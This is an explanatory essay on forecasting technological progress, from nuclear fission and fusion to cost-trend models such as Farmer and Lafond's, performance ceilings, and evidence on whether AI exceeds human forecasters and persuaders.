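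Rutherford was right about the experiments he was describing, in which physicists fired protons at nuclei. A proton that hit its target could release far more energy than it carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the apparatus used much more energy than it produced. He also did not underestimate the energy in the nucleus. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he feared that someone might release it before people had learned to live in peace.

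Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read about the speech in *The Times*. According to the American Nuclear Society's *80 years ago, Leo Szilard envisioned neutron chain reaction*, he thought of his answer at a London street crossing on 12 September, the day after the speech. The BBC's *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb* notes that his two accounts differ slightly in detail, but both describe the same idea. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered only the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them as they do protons. If an atom hit by one neutron released two, those could hit two more atoms and release four, and the number could keep doubling. After eighty doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

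Szilard didn't know which element would behave like this, or whether any would. He searched for years. In December 1938, after experiments with indium failed, he wrote to the British Admiralty suggesting that it withdraw his patent on the chain reaction. That month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the barium came from fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, which was the effect Szilard had been missing.

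Szilard spent years trying and failing to find the right element before a reactor using his concept worked on 2 December 1942. The American Nuclear Society writes that the concept "worked the first time it was tried", which is true of the reactor but leaves out that search.

Even after the discovery of fission, experts doubted that a chain reaction would work. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what that meant, put the chance at 10%. Fermi later led the team that built the first nuclear reactor.

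The goal was foreseeable, since H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs and atomic power into a 1914 novel, which Szilard had read. But before 1932 nobody could have described a reactor, because nobody knew that neutrons existed. From September 1933 Szilard could describe the principle but not the fuel. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that uranium nuclei might break into large pieces, so fission was not quite inconceivable before 1938, but other scientists paid little attention. By early 1939 physicists in several countries had most of the concepts they needed, but they still had to find out whether a reactor would work and how long it would take to build.

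A forecaster in 1930 could reasonably have given some probability to large-scale nuclear power by 1950, but would have had no good way to choose the number. The evidence that would have justified a high probability did not exist yet.

### Many routes to one goal

Rutherford was right about proton beams, but people could infer little from this about nuclear power in general, because there turned out to be another way to get it. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on Gwern.net, argues that pessimists often find a fatal problem with one design and wrongly conclude that nobody will reach the goal, even though only one design has to succeed.

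Flight is the essay's main example. In 1680 the Italian scientist Giovanni Borelli argued that human muscles are too weak for a person to fly by flapping artificial wings. He was essentially right, and he was careful to limit his conclusion to muscle power. His argument did not rule out human flight by other means, such as balloons, which get their lift from hot air or light gas, or aeroplanes, which use engines and fixed wings.

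Allowing for several ways to complete each step can change a forecast a great deal. The essay criticises a common argument against cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. A sceptic lists four necessary steps, gives each a 10% chance and multiplies them to get 0.01%. But suppose each step could be completed in five independent ways, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The chance of completing all four steps is then 0.41⁴, or about 2.8%, which is still low but about 280 times the sceptic's figure.

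This reasoning depends on the five ways being independent. If they all rely on the same unproven chemistry, they may all fail together, and having five adds little. The essay says that some technologies have a bottleneck of this kind, and that a law of physics can block every route at once. As evidence, it cites the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which pursued several approaches in parallel and succeeded, but these are famous because they succeeded. A fair test would also include well-funded goals that researchers pursued by many routes without reaching them.

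### Fusion power

The obvious candidate is fusion power, which would get energy by joining light nuclei, as the sun does, instead of splitting heavy ones. By the mid-1950s, people could describe it without any new concept. They had already released fusion energy with the hydrogen bomb in 1952, and in 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot and dense the fuel must be, and for how long, to produce more energy than it consumes.

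In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that within two decades somebody would find a way to control the release of fusion energy. He evidently meant a practical source of power, because he added that this would solve the world's energy problems for good. Seventy-one years later, no power station runs on fusion.

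Fusion research has made progress. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule, which released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, around a hundred times what the fusion produced.

Dates for individual machines have slipped too. In 2006, when governments signed the agreement to build ITER, a large experimental reactor in France, they expected it to start up in 2016. In 2024, the project's managers announced that research would begin in 2034, again ten years away, although the current plan is to start with a more complete machine.

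Popper's argument, at least in its simple form, doesn't explain these failures well. Bhabha had a clearly stated problem and physics that permitted a solution, and several competing designs soon followed. He didn't know how many smaller problems would have to be solved first, such as instabilities that let the hot fuel escape from magnetic fields. The designs also shared some obstacles, so their chances of success were never independent. Most, for example, need materials that can survive years of neutron bombardment.

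Fusion forecasts also depended on funding. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan that estimated when a demonstration fusion power plant would be ready under several possible budgets. The most generous budget led to a plant in 1990, a moderate one led to a plant in 2005, and the smallest never led to one. Spending later fell below even the smallest budget, a fact that people who joke that fusion is always thirty years away tend to leave out. The plan's dates may have been far too optimistic, but nobody can check them, because Congress never provided the money they depended on.

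## How forecast error grows along a trend

The obvious way to forecast the price of solar panels is to extend the trend in decades of past prices, a kind of record Homi Bhabha did not have for fusion power stations. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how far trend forecasts should miss, then checked the answer against past data. That brings trend forecasting somewhat closer to the prediction of eclipses, where astronomers know the size of their errors.

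Cost trends differ greatly between technologies. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 (in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. Over the same period, nuclear electricity in the United States generally became more expensive. Coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, after adjusting for inflation.

### A trend with shocks

Farmer and Lafond start from a general version of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by roughly the same percentage every year. Taking logarithms turns a constant percentage into a constant step. If *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, then:

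*y* next year = *y* this year + μ + *n*

Here μ is the *drift*, the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The random shock *n* varies from year to year around an average of zero, and its standard deviation, K, is the *volatility*. For transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. The cost therefore falls by about 39% in a typical year, but falls of 23% or 52% would not be unusual.

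Earlier researchers usually fitted a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and treated any departure from it as temporary. Suppose a factory fire pushes a price 20% above the line. Under the older approach, the forecast for next year is back on the line. In Farmer and Lafond's model, a *random walk with drift*, next year's fall starts from the higher price, with no tendency to return to the old line, so shocks accumulate. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts than the straight line on average, especially at short horizons.

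### Two sources of error

To forecast the cost τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take today's cost and assume that the average yearly change of the past *m* years will continue. Even if they knew the true average change, or drift, future shocks would make the forecast miss. Each year's shock has a variance of K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years of shocks contribute τK² to the variance of the forecast error.

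But nobody knows the true drift. An average of *m* past changes has a variance of K²/*m*, and the forecast repeats the same mistake every year. After τ years the mistake is τ times as large, so its variance is τ² times as large, or τ²K²/*m*. Past shocks are independent of future ones, which means that the two variances can simply be added:

expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/*m*)

When the forecast horizon is shorter than the record of past changes, future shocks contribute more to the error than the misjudged drift does. At longer horizons the drift contributes more, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

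With thirty years of past changes and a thirty-year horizon, τ + τ²/*m* is 30 + 30 = 60, and its square root is about 7.75. Multiplying by the transistor's volatility of 0.24 gives a typical error of 1.86 in the logarithm, which is a factor of about 6.4 in the cost. There is roughly a two-thirds chance that the actual cost will be within that factor of the forecast, in either direction. The same calculation for US milk, with a volatility of only 0.02, gives much smaller errors:

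| Horizon | Transistors | US milk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| 10 years | 2.4 | 1.08 |
| 20 years | 4.0 | 1.12 |
| 30 years | 6.4 | 1.17 |

(The milk data track a measure of performance instead of cost, but the arithmetic is the same.)

Transistor prices are therefore much harder to forecast decades ahead than milk prices. Even for transistors, a factor of 6.4 is small compared with the change the trend implies, since a drift of −0.50 would make them about three million times cheaper over thirty years.

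A longer record reduces the error, but only up to a point. With five past changes instead of thirty, the typical thirty-year error for transistors would be a factor of about 32. With an unlimited record, it would still be a factor of 3.7, because past data can't predict future shocks.

Forecasters also have to estimate the volatility, so the expected squared error, measured against that estimate, is larger by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), where *m* is the number of past changes. This factor is 1.07 for thirty changes and 2 for five. Shocks in neighbouring years also tend to go in the same direction, and correcting for this raises the thirty-year errors to a factor of about 12.6 for transistors and 1.24 for milk. Without this correction, the formula predicts squared errors only about half as large as those Farmer and Lafond observed.

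### Testing the formula on the past

Farmer and Lafond gathered the histories of 66 technologies, including chemicals, electronics, energy sources, household goods and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. They then made *hindcasts*, which are forecasts made as if from a past year. For each technology, they used only the previous six years of costs, which give five yearly changes, to forecast every later year in the record, and they repeated this from every possible starting year. This produced 8,212 hindcasts, and they used the 6,391 with horizons of twenty years or less.

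An error of a factor of two would be ordinary for transistors but very surprising for milk, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's recent volatility to make the errors comparable. The average squared error then grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. When they also adjusted for the horizon, the errors from all 53 technologies followed nearly the same probability distribution, which Farmer and Lafond had also predicted.

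The test is not fully independent, because Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation between shocks, 0.63 on their scale, to match the errors they were trying to explain. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gave only about 0.25, which predicts errors that are too small. They reasonably reply that no single value was guaranteed to fit all twenty horizons at once. But they could not establish that the model is correct, because most of the technologies' histories are too short.

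They also found that using more past data, up to sixteen yearly changes, reduced the errors about as much as expected if each technology's drift is constant. If trends had changed often, the older data would have been misleading. The only systematic error they noticed was that progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years.

Farmer and Lafond then used the method to forecast solar prices. The trend implies that a watt of capacity will cost about $0.15 in 2030, less than a fifth of the 2013 price. They gave a 5% chance that the 2030 price will be no lower than the 2013 price. The forecast may be wrong, but it is much less speculative than Bhabha's, because anyone can check how the same method performed on 53 technologies.

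### Why fast technologies are harder to forecast

Transistors improve much faster than milk production and are much more volatile. Farmer and Lafond found the same pattern across their whole collection of technologies. Volatility was approximately 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement, and this line accounted for 87% of the variation in volatility. A technology that improves by 5% a year would have a volatility of about 0.06, and one that improves by 50% a year would have about 0.40.

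They knew of no reason to expect this in advance, and offer two tentative explanations, neither of which they tested. Investment in technology, like other investments, may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or faster improvement may itself amplify fluctuations.

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) models a possible source of fluctuations. It treats a product as a set of connected parts, in which the slowest part to improve holds back the whole. When that part gets much better, the cost drops sharply and another part becomes the bottleneck for a while. Designs whose parts differ more in their connections are more likely to improve irregularly. This could explain why some technologies progress more steadily than others, but it doesn't obviously explain why faster-improving ones are more volatile.

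There is also less evidence for the pattern among the fastest-improving technologies. Only five of the 53 technologies improved by more than about 12% a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. A few extreme points can produce a high R² almost by themselves. A fit on logarithmic scales, which reduces their influence, still gives an R² of 0.73, so the pattern is probably real. But five technologies are limited evidence for applying it to others that improve very fast, including AI.

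Volatility may also help explain why old forecasts about computing did so well. Transistor costs had larger shocks than those of most technologies, but the shocks were small compared with the trend. Over twenty years, a drift of −0.50 a year lowers the logarithm of the cost by 10, while future shocks typically move it by about 1.1. For aluminium, the drift over twenty years is only −0.4 and the shocks typically come to 0.36, so even someone who knew the drift exactly would have to allow about a one-in-eight chance that aluminium would end up no cheaper. A forecaster in the 1960s who expected computers to become much cheaper could be right about that even if their estimate of the amount was off by a large factor.

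### Forecasting from production instead of time

Falling costs depend on more than the passage of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, studying aeroplane manufacture, proposed that the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles. This is known as Wright's law or the *experience curve*, and it may hold because people get better at making things with practice. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's gave the best forecasts.

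Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), however, found that Wright's law forecast only slightly better than a simple time trend. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, they repeated the hindcasting exercise with 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. The advantage appeared mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. They also gave Wright's law the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have.

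The two methods agree because production tends to grow exponentially, and cumulative production grows even more smoothly. If cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, a constant percentage fall in price per doubling is also a constant percentage fall per year. For solar panels, the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year, and the logarithm of price fell by 0.380 for each rise of 1 in the logarithm of cumulative production. Multiplying these gives a fall of 0.121 a year in the logarithm of price, which is what Lafond and colleagues got from the price data alone.

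The forecasts diverge when production departs from its trend. If a government starts subsidising a technology and production speeds up, for instance, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost. That prediction relies on production causing costs to fall, which Lafond and colleagues stress is not established. Falling costs could also cause production to rise, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

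### Trend models against experts

Mullins's comparison of trends with expert opinion depended heavily on one RAND panel. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made a fairer comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took six energy technologies whose costs researchers had asked experts to forecast, and made their own forecasts with four trend models, using data from before the forecast date. Then they compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

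The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' central estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, the Italian climate research centre where one of the team worked.

When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. This looks like overconfidence, because the experts' earlier ranges had often missed the actual outcome. A trend model's range comes from past fluctuations, so a forecaster's confidence can't make it narrower.

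But the costs of five of the six technologies fell faster than either method had predicted. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policies and markets changed across the whole energy sector. Because the same changes affected several technologies at once, the comparison is weaker evidence than six separate tests would be. The longest forecasts covered only ten years, and the team warns against concluding that models beat experts in general.

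Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Adjusting every expert forecast towards faster progress because experts had underestimated solar and wind would have made the nuclear forecasts worse.

A new technology may have no trend to extend, and experts may be the only source. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that experts seem to estimate costs worst for new technologies, and recommends asking them easier questions. In a method developed by Sievert and colleagues, experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customising. The researchers then look up how fast costs fell for older technologies with similar ratings. In a retrospective check on onshore wind and two kinds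 of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. That is promising, but the sample is small and favourable because all three technologies succeeded.

### Where the formula is weakest

Farmer and Lafond's formula needs a history of costs, so it can't be applied to fusion power, which has never been sold, or to inventions that nobody has thought of yet. Farmer and Lafond also used some hindsight in choosing which technologies to test. They looked at each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, and dropped 13 that were not clearly doing so. One was nuclear electricity, which a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave out. Its cost rose by roughly 13% a year in their data.

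The collection also came mostly from published studies of experience curves, and Lafond and colleagues accept that it is probably strongly biased. The measured errors are therefore best read as errors for technologies that keep improving. Anyone choosing among young technologies also risks picking one that doesn't improve.

Trends can also break. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve* (2015) found that in five of eight energy-related technologies, costs had begun to fall faster with each doubling of production, possibly because of government programmes to promote their use. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds a similar acceleration in the decline of space launch costs from around 2010. Farmer and Lafond's data include several breaks, so their measured errors already reflect breaks of ordinary size and frequency. A forecaster in 2009 could have used the formula to allow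 for that average risk, but not to predict that launch costs were about to fall faster.

The formula also doesn't account for the choice of model. *The structure of technological learning* projects the cost of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, and finds that defensible models give substantially different answers even when they assume the same percentage fall in cost per doubling. For example, the models differ on whether production in one region lowers costs for factories in another.

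The most serious weakness in forecasts decades ahead is the shortage of long records. Most of the 53 histories cover fewer than 25 years. The record for US milk covers 79, and a long record yields many more hindcasts than a short one. The record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list imply that milk supplies 1,431 of the 1,821 hindcasts with horizons beyond twenty years, and about 96% of those at thirty years or more. They report that including all these longer horizons hardly changes their results, but this is mainly evidence about milk. The thirty-year error of 6.4 for transistors is itself extrapolated from a formula that researchers have tested mostly at shorter horizons.

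Newer evidence covers longer horizons, but it concerns how widely people adopt a technology. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of work on forecasting models at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. A later study from the institute, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), uses data on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Adoption typically followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then rapid, then level. Hindcasts that started when a technology had reached 5% of its eventual spread were typically right to within a factor of two, even decades ahead.

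That is better than one might expect from the record of futurists. But all 120 technologies became widespread, which nobody could have been sure of at the 5% mark. Tankwa (2026) warns in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* that people who fit such curves to technologies in their early phase are especially prone to overconfidence. Wagenvoort and colleagues' 90% range for the electricity that solar power will supply in 2050 is suitably wide, running from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16.

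## What a ceiling does to a forecast, and how high AI's may be

Solar panels became more than two thousand times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, but their efficiency could never have improved that much. In 1961 the physicists William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated that a solar cell with a single light-absorbing junction can turn at most about 30% of sunlight into electricity. Later researchers used a more realistic spectrum of sunlight and got about 34%. Better manufacturing can't remove this limit, because some light carries too little energy for the material to absorb, and some carries more than the cell can use, so the surplus turns into heat.

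The best silicon cells in 1961 had an efficiency of about 14%. A forecaster who trusted the calculated ceiling knew that this could only slightly more than double, no matter how far ahead they were forecasting. Today's laboratory record for silicon is a little over 27%. If a technology can at most double and is unlikely to get worse, a forecast within that range is unlikely to miss by more than a factor of two. For the transistor, by contrast, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical thirty-year error of a factor of 6.4 in either direction.

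A ceiling only limits a forecast if it applies to the quantity being forecast, though. Shockley and Queisser's limit is on solar cells' efficiency, so prices could keep falling. It also covers only cells with a single light-absorbing material. Cells that stack two materials, each absorbing a different part of the spectrum, have already passed 34%.

Cost can also set a ceiling, which is harder to see in advance. Airliners went from about 330 km/h in the DC-3 of 1936 to about 900 km/h in the Boeing 707 of 1958. Extending that trend would have given roughly 2,500 km/h by 1980, and this looked about right for a while after Concorde began carrying passengers at more than 2,000 km/h in 1976. But drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than slower aircraft, and only fourteen entered airline service. The last one retired in 2003, and a Boeing 787 today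 cruises at about 900 km/h.

With hindsight, the best forecast in 1958 was that airliner speeds would not change. A forecaster who knew the economic limit on speed could have said so with confidence. Few people seem to have known it, since the British, French, American and Soviet governments all funded supersonic airliners in the 1960s.

### Early growth hides the limit

Forecasters often describe growth towards a ceiling with the *logistic curve*, an S shape like the one Wagenvoort and colleagues found in the spread of technologies. If *x* is the level of performance, *L* is the ceiling and *k* is the growth rate far below the ceiling, then:

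growth per year = *k* × *x* × (1 − *x*/*L*)

While *x* is tiny compared with *L*, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is almost exponential. The percentage growth rate falls to half of *k* when *x* reaches half the ceiling, and it approaches zero as *x* approaches *L*. A technology that starts at 1 reaches a level of *L* / (1 + (*L* − 1)e^(−*kt*)) after *t* years.

Suppose two technologies are both at a level of 1, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. They initially grow at 0.99*k* and 0.9999*k* a year, a difference of about 1%. Time in the table is in growth periods of 1/*k* years, each long enough for unlimited growth to multiply the level by about 2.7.

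| Growth periods | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 60 | 146 |
| 10 | 99.6 | 6,900 |

Real data are noisy, so the early differences between the two curves are nearly useless for telling them apart. At the transistor's pace, a growth period lasts two years. After four years the curves differ by about 6%, but shocks as large as those in the transistor's record would typically have moved either one by a factor of 1.6. The gap between the curves becomes larger than the typical effect of the shocks only after about ten years, when the lower curve has already reached 60% of its ceiling.

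A forecaster who gives each ceiling a 50% chance therefore expects either about 100 or about 6,900 after ten periods. The average, about 3,500, would be about 35 times too high in the first case and about half the actual value in the second.

Not knowing the ceiling widens a forecast only if one of the plausible ceilings is low enough to slow growth before the forecast date. If the two ceilings are 10,000 and a million, the curves stand at about 146 and 148 after five growth periods, because neither limit has slowed growth much yet. Distant limits may also explain why forecasters in 1967 did well on computing without knowing where those limits lay.

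AI's ceiling could be close to the level of the best people. AI systems are reaching that level now, so if the ceiling is there, progress should soon slow. This is hard to forecast because progress so far would have looked much the same if the ceiling were far higher.

### The case for a ceiling far above people

No law of physics limits ability to the human level. The human brain evolved under constraints that don't apply to a computer, such as having to fit through the birth canal. The blogger Scott Alexander has also pointed out that evolution on the African savanna didn't select people for getting the best possible score in a forecasting contest.

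Machines also have advantages that don't depend on deeper insight. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* (2025) recounts a scenario in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google making a million copies of an AI equivalent of its star engineers, with their skills and judgment intact. Copying raises the amount of work AI can do, but it may not raise the quality of the best work. Second Thoughts similarly objects that the world may already have enough Nobel-level scientists to find most of the ideas that are ready to be found.

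Games provide the clearest evidence that the best human players can be far from the limit of what is possible. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. A year later AlphaGo Zero beat that version of AlphaGo by a hundred games to none. If Lee had been playing near the limit of what Go allows, no program could have opened a gap that wide.

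Mathematics is a more recent case. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research-level problems, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours each, with no human help. The best system solved nine. In June the best model had solved six or seven of the previous ten, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). The problems ranged from topology to statistics, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of them for $36. Probably no mathematician could do that in a day. But the problems had known solutions of at most twelve pages, so the test mainly shows speed and breadth.

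In November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof also covers a more general version. This is better evidence of how far AI's abilities may extend. Yet AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) also records a separate proof of the general version, which people produced without AI and announced on the same day. AI now works at the level of the best mathematicians, but this proof was evidently not beyond people.

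These results are strong evidence that people are below the ceiling in chess, Go and the speed of doing mathematics, but much weaker evidence about other tasks. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, and even the most intelligent machine imaginable could only draw against that child.

### The case that people are already near the limit

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that some important tasks are more like noughts and crosses than Go. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error" from randomness in the events themselves, and that people already perform close to the limit this sets.

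For example, if forecasters are again penalized by the squared gap between forecast and outcome, even a perfect forecaster will average a penalty of 0.24 on events with a 60% chance, and greater intelligence can't reduce that.

However, the chance depends on what the forecaster knows. With better polls, a forecaster might put a candidate's chance of winning an election at 90% instead of 60%, and the lowest expected penalty would fall to 0.09. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, accept this and say they never meant a number fixed for all time. They argue that forecasting isn't like chess, where huge amounts of computation give a decisive advantage. They think trained teams with fairly simple tools can extract almost all the useful information in the data.

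"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. It predicts the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The paper admits that these predictions need sharpening, because it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration or limited patience.

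Neither prediction sets a general ceiling on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. But people who can use the same AI can hardly do worse than it, because they can copy its answer. The two predictions are more informative than this comparison because they concern specific tasks and, for forecasting, limit people to simple tools.

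### AI forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one how likely it was that Americans' rate of colds would halve by 2040. It answered 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8%. A human *superforecaster*, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave 5% to 10%. The three forecasts are strikingly close, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they were right or shared a mistake.

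On shorter-term questions, AI has caught up quickly. In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) mentioned that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

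But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. It considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but its *Not So Fast* (2026) raises reasonable objections. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams consistently beat individuals. Since Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is especially about teams, ForecastBench doesn't test it well.

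The forecasting website Metaculus runs a better test, with new human forecasts each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the people did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

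Bots have done better in open contests. In August 2026, they held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's Summer Cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. By November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander considered AI at least as good as top human forecasters on ordinary questions. Experts he consulted thought it was still worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

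The forecasting prediction has held so far. AI has not meaningfully outperformed a trained team in any test with a proper human comparison. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, treats the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be, which is premature for forecasting. But Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a lasting limit, and two seasons with a gap close to zero between bots and humans are too few to tell whether the bots have reached one or are still improving and will pass human level.

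Another result is consistent with the task itself limiting accuracy. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the ForecastBench questions that came with a market price. After correcting for the number of forecasters tested, he found that neither the AI systems nor the superforecasters had reliably beaten the price they were shown. If forecasters with very different methods all reach about the same score, the price may already reflect most of the available information. However, a founder told Alexander that his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, which would be hard to do without beating market prices. His result may be unrepresentative, since founders whose AI lost money are less likely to mention it.

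Even if accuracy has a limit near human level, AI can do much more research than people can. De Neufville estimates that a model does in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, an AI forecaster read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A human team could do the same, but it would rarely be worth the effort.

### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 typed conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

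People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the debaters shifted these ratings by 8.3 points on average and AI shifted them by about 14. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching with the AI that had outperformed them. The coached debaters shifted ratings by 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

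AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

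This undercuts Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. They acknowledge that speed is an important human limitation but think it doesn't matter for most tasks. In typed persuasion, speed seems to explain the whole gap. The best human persuaders were not close to the limit of what is achievable in fourteen minutes of text.

The survey result doesn't refute what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, because people lose nothing by changing their opinion about a policy in a survey. In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7. But Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out this kind of evidence a year earlier, when they discussed a study in which people could give up a £20 bonus and objected that people often donate to charity voluntarily. A direct test would have to involve persuading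 people to give up something they clearly did not want to lose, which would be hard to do ethically.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared for both.

### Ability and effect in the world

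A persuasive AI can change many minds only if people talk to it about the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people who used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally. After eight weeks, support had moved by an estimated 1 percentage point, indistinguishable from zero, although a more sensitive scale showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

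The main obstacle was a lack of opportunity. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% still never saw it mentioned. The covert conversations show that little of the ability AI demonstrated in the open ones may reach people in ordinary use.

The same distinction matters for technology in general. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the program AlphaZero could teach itself chess in a few hours because it could play against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to test each improvement on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. New medicines need trials on patients, and greater intelligence can't shorten a five-year follow-up. Regulators can slow progress further, as they do with medical devices.

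Adoption takes time even when nobody's safety is at stake. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around production lines, almost forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar pattern over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. AI research may be an exception, because a laboratory can use its own new system immediately.

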